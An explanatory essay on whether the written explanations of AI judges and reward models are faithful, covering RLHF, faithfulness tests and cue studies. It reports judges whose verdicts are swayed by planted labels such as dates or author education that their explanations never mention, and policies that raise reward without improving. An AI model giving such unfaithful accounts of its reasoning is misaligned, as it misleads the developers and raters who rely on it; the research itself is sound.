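# The reliability of explanations given by AI judges and reward models

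## AI judges, reward models and the explanations they produce

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess answers, usually ones written by other language models. It takes a question and one or more answers and outputs a verdict, which can be a score, a preferred answer or a tie. A reward model also assesses answers, but developers use its verdicts or scores to train another model. The two categories overlap, because any judge becomes a reward model once somebody trains a model on its verdicts.

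Many of these systems also write out reasons. A judge comparing two answers to a medical question might write a paragraph saying that one answer omits a drug interaction, then pick the other. Evidence is needed to establish whether that paragraph describes how the judge reached its decision, although readers naturally take it that way. The word "reliable" also covers several different properties of an explanation.

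### What a judge receives and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper substitute for human votes on chatbot answers, and described three set-ups, which developers can combine. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, from 1 to 10 in their prompt. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a model solution, which is useful for mathematics. A later survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), writes the general case as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ takes $n$ candidate answers and returns a result $R$, such as a score for each or a ranking.

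The default pairwise prompt, which many later prompts resemble, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge must begin with a comparison and a short explanation, and end with a letter code for A, B or a tie.

Zheng and colleagues counted the explanation as one of the method's two main benefits, alongside scale, because the judge's output is interpretable when it includes reasons as well as scores. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, likewise say that written critiques expose the rationale behind each judgment. But a readable critique exposes the rationale only if it describes what actually produced the verdict, and instructing the judge to explain does not guarantee that.

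### How a reward model trains another model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training a model towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily specify. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

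OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the standard example. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect data. The reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.

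The reward model replaces the contractors in the last step because that step needs far more ratings than they could supply; Lambert describes thousands or millions of batches. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want, and a policy can learn to raise the reward without improving its answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the model it started as.

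The contractors' reasons played no part in the reward model's training. It learned from rankings alone.

### A score without reasons

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A reads, "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta sits in cooler water. Give it a few extra minutes and taste it." Answer B reads, "Water boils at a higher temperature up there, so the pot takes longer to reach the boil." Answer B is wrong about the boiling point.

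A score-only reward model reads the question $x$ together with one answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs this number where the original would have predicted the next word. To connect the numbers with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

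$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives Answer A a score of 2.1 and Answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three people in four would choose A.

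The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same 0.75, and a score of 2.1 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

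Training makes the observed choices more probable under the model. For each pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. If the contractor chose A, the scores above give a loss of about 0.29. If the contractor chose B, the loss is about 1.39, and the training algorithm moves the two scores closer together and then moves B's above A's.

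The label doesn't record why a contractor preferred one response. One contractor may have chosen A because B gets the physics wrong, and another because A includes a useful tip, but both produce the same label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of Bradley-Terry training, because the objective contains the preference but not the qualities that decided it or their relative weight. The model has to infer these from statistical patterns across many comparisons, and it may learn to reward surface features that happen to correlate with winning. Researchers have methods for describing in words what a score-only model rewards, but the model itself outputs only the number.

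### Models that write and then decide

A generative reward model produces its verdict the way a chatbot produces an answer. In the notation of *CAMEL* (2026), the model receives a question and two answers, generates a text $J$, and then generates a verdict token $v$, which is either A or B. (A token is roughly a word or part of one.) The text offers some transparency that a bare score does not, but each token the model writes requires more computation.

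Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and developers have several ways to get one from a judge's verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common one, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the verdict token. A probability of 0.9 on "A" therefore gives Answer A a higher reward than a probability of 0.6 would. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge a list of weighted criteria and asks for a true-or-false verdict on each. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the criteria for the pasta question are "states that water boils at a lower temperature" (weight 3), "names lower air pressure as the cause" (weight 2) and "advises a longer cooking time" (weight 1). Answer A meets the criteria on temperature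 and cooking time, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Answer B meets none and scores 0. The judge may also write a paragraph about each criterion, but the formula does not use those paragraphs.

Generative reward models do not always explain their judgments. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, includes one that outputs only "A" or "B", which gives the reader no more reasons than a score-only model does, and another that reasons before it chooses.

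A correct verdict also doesn't show what kind of reasoning came with it. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with several reasoning texts for one comparison. One contains faulty reasoning and ends in the wrong choice. Another reaches the right choice through a convoluted and uncertain argument, and another reaches it directly, based on which answer followed the user's instruction.

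### Before the verdict, after it, or after a long chain of thought

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An explanation can therefore influence a judge's verdict only if the judge writes it before the verdict.

If the explanation comes before the verdict, as in the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the model uses it as input when choosing a verdict. A sentence about boiling points can then push the verdict towards Answer A. But the model's probabilities may already have favoured A once it had processed the two answers, in which case the sentence changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues, who call this order "Critique+Verdict", suggest that it could also do harm, because a weak judge may write a mistaken critique that then skews its verdict.

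In the order called "Verdict+Critique", the judge gives its verdict first and its explanation second. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing the security of mobile-network software, uses a judge of this type. The judge outputs four sub-scores between 0 and 1 and then a short paragraph of rationale, an order meant to keep the rationale from influencing the scores. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it, but could still accurately describe why the judge reached it.

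Some AI judges write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step working, before their final answer. Zheng and colleagues used a modest form of this for mathematics questions by prompting the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the two answers. Newer judges write much longer chains of thought, and *Think Twice* (2025) lists "reasoning reward models" as a separate class. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, reports that its generative reward model had to start from a model that reasons before responding, a conclusion reached after an attempt with an ordinary model failed.

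Such a judge may produce a long chain of thought, then a short explanation with the verdict. Users often see only the short explanation. If the judge discusses Answer A's friendly tone at length in its chain of thought but mentions only the boiling point in the short explanation, these users cannot tell that it considered tone.

### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a judge prefers Answer A and explains, "Answer A is better because it gets the boiling point right." Even if this sentence is true, we can ask five separate questions about it.

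The explanation is faithful if the boiling point actually produced the verdict. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, the explanation is unfaithful even if the physics is correct.

Does it support the verdict? Here one hides the verdict, reads the explanation alone and infers which answer won. This sentence passes easily.

Whether the explanation matches human reasons depends on why the people who also preferred A did so. They may mention the boiling point, or they may mostly have liked the advice to taste the pasta.

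A generative judge may not give the same explanation twice, because it normally samples its words at random from a probability distribution, whereas a score-only model returns the same number for the same input. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) builds this difference into its mathematics. Lambert mentions a common remedy, setting the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness) to zero, but this does not protect against small changes in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and described the first as more detailed and wider in range. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 described the other answer, now shown first, in almost the same terms.

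Would another model give it? A second judge with the same prompt might also choose A, but for the cooking tip.

A yes to any one of these does not bring the others with it:

| Yes | No | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Matches human reasons | The judge picks A for its length and writes so; people who picked A cite the boiling point. |
| Supports the verdict | Faithful | The sentence about the boiling point fits A, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first. |
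| Matches human reasons | Supports the verdict | The explanation cites B's error, as people do, and the verdict is B. |
| The judge repeats it | Another model gives it | One judge cites the boiling point in every run; a second always cites the cooking tip. |
| Another model gives it | Faithful | Two models write the same sentence, and both pick A for its length. |

In real grading too, two graders can make the same criticism and give very different scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on an essay from the Thai bar exam. One human examiner gave it 1.0 because it omitted the decisive legal provision. Claude 4.6 Opus's main criticism was the same omission, but it gave the essay 5.5, closer to the 7.0 from another examiner, who considered the provision implicit in the essay.

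Terms in this literature can mislead. Zhang and colleagues use "critique-verdict consistency" to mean whether an explanation supports its verdict, and they measure separately how often repeated calls agree. In *ReasonGRM*, "self-consistency" means the coherence of a reasoning text, which Chen and colleagues estimate from the average probability the model gave to its own tokens. Knowing that this average is high does not answer any of the five questions.

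### Who reads the explanations

Developers read a judge's explanations to find out why it keeps marking down a certain kind of answer. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none for this purpose, because it leads them to fix the wrong thing. Human raters read explanations when deciding whether to accept or overrule a verdict. They can tell whether an explanation is plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but a judge can give a plausible explanation for a verdict it reached on other grounds.

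Researchers also use other models to check explanations. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) contains a prompt for one such checker, which receives the question, both answers and the judge's rationale, and decides whether the rationale gives a substantive reason for the choice. Identifying a specific factual error in the rejected answer counts, but a generic remark that one answer is more accurate does not, nor does a point about formatting or brevity. The sentence about the boiling point would pass. Zhang and colleagues instead have their checker decide whether the critique logically supports the verdict. Neither checker has access to the computation that produced the verdict, so a pass from either does not show that the explanation is faithful.

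The policy being trained usually receives only the reward. Some developers train reward models on reasons as well as verdicts, but in the usual setup an explanation can affect the policy only by changing the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, although the instruction to write one might.

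## What it means for a judge's explanation to be faithful

Most researchers in this area use the definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. For a judge, the prediction is the verdict.

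Faithfulness is also different from accuracy about the answers. Suppose a judge has wrongly learned that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, and picks Answer B "because it gets the boiling point right". The explanation is faithful because it gives the actual reason for the verdict, even though the physics is wrong, and a developer can use it to find the judge's mistake. An explanation can also get the physics right and be unfaithful, if it comes from the judge that picks whichever answer comes first.

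Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-written reasons doesn't work either, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Even an explanation that helps users may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

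They also think a yes-or-no standard is unworkable, because any readable explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. On that view, a judge's explanations might be faithful enough to rely on for mathematics answers but not for essays.

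### Matching the computation or predicting the behaviour

The definition does not specify what a model's "reasoning process" is. An explanation is faithful in a strong sense if the factors it names are the ones the model's internal computation used to produce the verdict. It is faithful in a behavioural sense if a reader can use it to predict what the judge will do on this case and similar ones.

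*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness as consistency with the model's answer-generating behaviour. In one of its tests, the researchers edit an explanation slightly so that it supports a different answer, then give the model the original question and the edited explanation in a fresh session. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the explanation as faithful. A model that accepts any explanation it is given would always pass this test, regardless of what produced its original answer.

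"Faithful" also has a third sense, which is easy to confuse with the other two. *C2-Faith* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it supports its answer with sound steps and none missing. This is close to explanation-verdict agreement, and a reader can check it from the text alone.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the popular tests do not measure faithfulness in the strong sense. Those tests edit a model's input or its written reasoning and then compare outputs, so they measure self-consistency, meaning whether the outputs fit together. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but a model can be self-consistent without being faithful, because one part of the network could produce the answer and a different part could produce a matching explanation. They compare the tests to a police interrogation,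 where a suspect whose story has held up so far may still slip at the next question, so a pass is always provisional. They would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which uses internal signals that the suspect can't easily suppress.

They back this up by running the tests on the same 11 models and 5 tasks. On questions about causation, 86% of Llama 2 13B's explanations counted as faithful under a test that adds a suggested answer to the prompt, but 4% did under a test that cuts the reasoning short. GPT-2 scored 100% on the first test and 0% on the second because it did not react to the edits, which counts as faithful under the first and unfaithful under the second. These models are old, but newer ones would not remove the disagreement, because it comes from the tests.

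Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They acknowledge that this too measures self-consistency, although it gives a little more insight into the model's inner workings.

There are two replies to Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests compare outputs without examining the process behind them. First, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose tests are among those criticised, does not present any single test as conclusive. Each is meant to rule out one kind of failure. Second, reasoning written before the verdict is part of the input to it, so editing that reasoning intervenes on the process as well as allowing two outputs to be compared. The objection is therefore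 strongest for tests of explanations written after the verdict. It keeps some force for tests of reasoning written before it, because an edit can show that the text mattered without showing that the judge used it the way a human reader would.

### Hard cases

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, write the strong sense as an equation for judges:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

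Here $r$ is the judge's ranking, $X$ is the evidence in the texts it compares, and $e$ is the explanation. Given the evidence, the explanation should not change the probability of the ranking.

An empty explanation satisfies this equation. So does "Answer A is better", which makes no false claims about how the judge decided because it makes no claims about it. The behavioural sense handles this case better, since an empty explanation doesn't help a reader predict the next verdict. A usable definition must require an explanation to name the main causes of the verdict and avoid naming false ones.

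The equation also excludes some explanations that seem faithful. If a judge works through a calculation in writing and this changes its verdict, the equation does not hold. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use nearly the opposite criterion. They measure how much reading the explanation raises the odds the model gives to its own prediction, so an explanation that satisfies the equation of Tapwal and colleagues would score zero.

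Zhao and Daumé reason that an explanation cannot be faithful if it supports a prediction and its opposite equally well. In their experiments on spotting fake reviews, 62% to 86% of explanations from three older model families failed the measure, and they conclude that those explanations were unfaithful. The score alone doesn't seem to me enough to support that conclusion, because an explanation may restate something the model had already taken into account, and would then add little or nothing to the odds.

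A judge can also give human reasons that it did not use. For example, it might learn to write the kind of critique people write but pick whichever answer is longer. Longer answers are often better, so its critiques will fit many of its verdicts and even predict new ones. Only cases where the longer answer is worse will reveal the mismatch. Its explanations are all unfaithful in the strong sense, but whether they pass a test of behavioural faithfulness depends on which cases the tester chooses.

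*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives evidence that real judges can be in a similar position. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. They then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to predict the human labels, and it reached 84.6%. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The models therefore contained information about which answer was better, even though their verdicts were often wrong. A judge in that state could describe a real difference in quality that had no effect on its choice, but Mukherjee and Sitaram studied verdicts, not explanations,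 so they did not test whether this happens.

Finally, a judge can have two reasons for a verdict, each sufficient alone. Suppose a judge would pick Answer A for its correct physics even without the cooking tip, and for the tip even without the physics, but cites only the physics. Deleting either one from Answer A leaves the verdict unchanged, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that give different results here. The physics fails the first, which removes the cited material and checks whether the decision changes, but passes the second, which keeps only the cited material and checks whether the decision stays the same. The explanation is accurate but incomplete, and a tester has to remove both reasons together to find that out.

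### The argument from order

Many people find an explanation more credible when the judge writes it before the verdict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The judge writes the text before the verdict.
2. The verdict depends on the text.
3. Therefore the reasons in the text are the judge's reasons.

The output shows whether a judge wrote its explanation before its verdict. But Lanham and colleagues point out that this order does not imply that the explanation affected the verdict, since the verdict may already have been fixed before the judge wrote anything.

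Even if a verdict depends on the text of the explanation, the explanation may not give the real reasons for it. Suppose the judge writes four sentences comparing the answers, then "B is better overall", then the verdict B. The verdict may depend only on that closing phrase. In that case, changing the phrase to "A is better overall" would flip the verdict, while rewriting the four sentences would have no effect. The four sentences may have led to the closing phrase, but the phrase may also already have been fixed before the judge wrote them.

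A verdict can depend on a critique's text in other ways that don't involve its stated reasons. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content. The choice of words may carry information that a human reader does not notice. An irrelevant cue, such as an author label, may also shape a critique that never mentions it, and the verdict then follows from that critique.

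The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that the verdict depends on the content of the stated reasons and that no important unstated factor determined both the reasons and the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues try to ensure part of this with their Proof-Before-Preference protocol. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. The protocol then locks the notes, and the judge has to score the summaries from the notes alone. If the judge complies, the summaries can affect the scores only through the notes. But the protocol can't prevent the judge from writing slanted notes.

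### Interfering with the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answers changed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. Most pieces were three to six sentences long.

The truncation test cuts off the model's reasoning at successive points, from before the first sentence to the end, and makes the model answer at each one. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the answer with full reasoning differed from the answer with none less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it differed more than 60% of the time. The model and prompt were the same throughout, so how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task.

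They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. A second model changed the 24% to 20%, and the first model continued from the altered text. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Inserting mistakes ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as truncating the reasoning did.

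In a further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helped. In another, paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against the phrasing containing hidden information.

These tests transfer easily to a judge, but the results need careful reading:

| Change to the judge's reasoning | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
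|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The missing part mattered, though perhaps only the closing phrase | The text was idle, or the judge had another sufficient route to the verdict |
| Insert an error and let the judge continue | The judge followed the altered text | The judge ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
| Replace it with dots | Something about the text mattered | The judge did not need the text for this verdict |
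| Reword it | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost some content | The exact wording was unimportant |

To separate the reasons from the closing phrase, the tester can then keep the comparison and delete the phrase, or keep the phrase and reverse the comparison.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. A plausible explanation is that a capable model can often answer without the written reasoning. If the same holds for judges, the written reasons are least likely to affect the verdict when a strong judge makes an easy comparison, such as the one about pasta. But the models in the study date from 2023 and answered exam questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current judge.

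More recent work has used these methods to question other tests of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that a cue test had classed as unfaithful because it never mentioned a planted hint, and replaces it with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful under this second test. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair if faithfulness means that the answer depends on the reasoning, since a text can contribute to an answer and still leave something out. But the omitted hint may be the most important part for someone who wants to know why a judge reached its verdict.

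*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studies a task closer to judging, in which a model decides whether a claim is true and justifies its decision. The model, LLaDA, can fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could set a wrong verdict in advance and have the model fill in the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the correct verdict instead.

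In the reverse experiment, LLaDA's verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. Yet the model normally reached its verdict within the first few steps, before writing most of the justification, which it then took into account in later steps. An early verdict can therefore still change, and finding one does not prove that the later text has no effect on the verdict. These results do not establish whether a judge that writes from left to right behaves the same way.

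### Reading the verdict from internal activations

Researchers can also look for a judge's verdict in its activations before the judge writes it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe on activations from the first step of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe scored 0.787, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, nearly as well as a probe that used the whole reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) uses findings like this to argue that a decisive part of the computation is often present in hidden states before it appears in the text, though it acknowledges that this depends on the task.

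However, early signs that an answer will probably be wrong don't show that the model has already chosen that answer. A hard question may produce these signs long before the model settles on any answer. The title of *Hidden Error Awareness* describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

If used carelessly, a probe trained to identify a judge's answer may also mislead, because what seems to be a decision for B may only be a sign that the next words are "Answer B". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined the moment just before a model names a wrong candidate in the middle of its reasoning. In the small model Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe trained on the same activations to identify the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Accuracy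 for the final answer was still only 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but reached 85.7% one token before.

This does not rule out early decisions in general. In a second experiment, on exam questions with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, Han and colleagues used a probe that detected the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the experiments, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

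Mukherjee and Sitaram altered the activations of 41 judges as well as reading them. When they copied in activations from a run on a changed input, the verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers, but they could read the verdict directly only at 91%. A probe can therefore miss a verdict that the model's internal state already determines. These percentages refer to layers within one pass through the network, not to positions in a written critique, so they do not show that a judge decides before it starts to write.

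Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge, that changing an internal component changes the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information to decide. They establish the first two but leave open the third, which strong faithfulness requires. To show that a judge's verdict was fixed before it wrote its explanation, an experimenter would need to decode the verdict with a probe before the critique begins, rule out that the probe was detecting the next words instead, and show that no reasonable change to the critique changes the verdict.

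### Judges that reason are more accurate

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their thinking mode on and off. It tested each judge on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, using both orders of every pair. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points and used 1.82 times the computation. Giving the non-thinking judge seven worked examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points at 8.16 times the computation.

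Thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons. On safety, it raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.7%, and a non-thinking judge with a written rubric did better, at 95.3%. Thinking also made verdicts more stable under irrelevant changes, such as a note claiming that 90% of people preferred one answer. Average consistency rose from about 85% to 91%.

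*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to check steps. It gave limited gains on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. Both studies used small models from one family, so the size of the benefit may be quite different for the strongest current judges.

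Better accuracy is good evidence that reasoning affects some verdicts, but poor evidence that the written reasons are faithful. An average gain of 10.5 points requires the verdict to change in roughly one comparison in ten. The judge could have reached the other nine verdicts without its reasoning, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which explanations belong to which group. Accuracy also depends only on whether the verdict matches a label, not on the explanation. A judge could become more accurate because thinking mode makes it check the code properly, yet give a short explanation that praises the code's readability instead.

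Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy or lowers it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than those for any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, but the answers still depended on it more than those for four tasks where accuracy improved.

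Harmful reasoning can be better evidence than helpful reasoning that a judge's verdict depends on its reasoning. In some of the failures that *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes, the judge widened the scope of the evaluation, brought in irrelevant considerations and chose the wrong answer. If the same judge chooses correctly without reasoning, those considerations may well have caused the error, and a tester can delete them to see whether the correct verdict returns.

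## Influences on the verdict that the explanation leaves out

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is difficult because nobody knows in advance what caused the verdict. A cue test gets around this by planting a possible cause. For the pasta question, the steps would be:

1. Show the judge both answers, with a note that Answer A dates from 2025 and Answer B from 1950.
2. Record the verdict and the explanation.
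3. Swap the two dates, keep every other word the same, and ask again.
4. Compare the two verdicts, and search both explanations for any mention of the dates.

Suppose the judge picks whichever answer carries the 2025 label and praises its clarity both times. The date decided the verdict, but neither explanation mentions it, so the cue test has shown that they are unfaithful. If the judge picks Answer A both times, the dates did not decide the verdict, but the judge may have relied on something else the tester didn't plant, so the test can't establish that its explanations are faithful.

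The method comes from research on question answering. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman biased models towards a particular answer and found that the models' written reasoning justified that answer without revealing the bias. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in questions given to models that write long chains of thought. The models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them.

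*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) cites both studies and applies the method to judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it 2025 and the second answer 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a difference of 30 percentage points. Labels naming a human expert and an unknown source produced a difference of 18 points. Gemini reacted less to dates, but its choices on LitBench moved by 22 points when the labels credited one story to a human and the other to a language model. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

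### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a larger version with six judges and labels for the answer's source, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They again used 100 pairs from each dataset. Their verdict shift rate measures how much swapping the labels changes the verdicts, and their cue acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that refer to the label. The results for dates were:

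| Judge | ELI5: shift (points) | ELI5: explanations mentioning the date | LitBench: shift (points) | LitBench: explanations mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

All six judges favoured answers with the newer date. GPT-4o's two shifts are identical to those in *The Silent Judge*, so they may come from the same runs and should not count as a replication.

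Education had the largest effect of any label. It moved Qwen3-235B's verdicts towards the "educated" author by 51 points on ELI5 and by 74 on the stories in LitBench. Education came up in 76% of the model's ELI5 explanations but only 13% of its explanations about stories. Labels for the author's age moved verdicts by 7 to 31 points, always towards the older author, but age never came up in any judge's explanations about stories. Gender labels had little net effect and never came up in any explanation.

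A judge can mention a label that had no visible effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations and Gemma in 25%, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only 3 points and 0 points respectively. The paper does not explain how it identified mentions, or whether a remark that ethnicity is irrelevant would count as one.

The entries in Marioriyad and colleagues' tables average to a shift of about 15 points on ELI5 and 19 on LitBench, which is smaller than the 18 and 23 stated in the text but in the same direction. Explanations mentioned the label about 10% of the time on ELI5 and 1% on LitBench. The researchers suggest that open-weight models are more transparent than closed ones, but this rests mostly on Gemma and Qwen. Llama is also open-weight, and its explanations mentioned the label at most 7.5% of the time for any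 kind of label.

### How much the two rates can show

The paper's methods section defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels are swapped, but its captions define it as the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under the two arrangements. The tables must use the second definition, because they contain negative numbers and a proportion can't be negative.

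The difference between these definitions matters most when the reported shift is small. If 20 verdicts move towards the male label and 22 towards the female label, 42 have changed but the reported shift is −2. The gender results therefore show no consistent preference for men or women, but the labels may still have changed individual verdicts.

A small shift can also be due to chance. On ELI5, four of the six judges moved 6 points towards answers labelled as human over answers labelled as a language model's. That could mean that the verdict moved towards the human label in 13 pairs and away from it in 7. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

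For large shifts, the second definition makes the result stronger, because the number of changed verdicts must be at least as large as the net shift. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on LitBench means that at least 71 of the 100 verdicts changed with the dates.

The acknowledgement rate has a different problem. It averages over all explanations, including those for verdicts that the labels did not change. Qwen3-235B's 57% on ELI5 corresponds to 114 of 200 explanations. Its 32-point shift requires at least 32 changed pairs, which have 64 explanations in total. If only those pairs changed, all 114 mentions could be in the other 136 explanations, or all 64 could contain a mention. The published figure is therefore compatible with any rate from 0% to 100% in the cases where the date mattered.

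Some results hold despite this problem. When the overall rate is zero, as for Claude 3 Haiku, it is zero among the changed verdicts too. Qwen3-235B's explanations for changed pairs mentioned education labels more often for factual answers than for stories. On the factual answers in ELI5, its figures imply that at least 53% of these explanations mentioned the label. On the stories in LitBench, at least 74 pairs changed and only 26 explanations mentioned education, so for at least 48 changed pairs neither explanation did.

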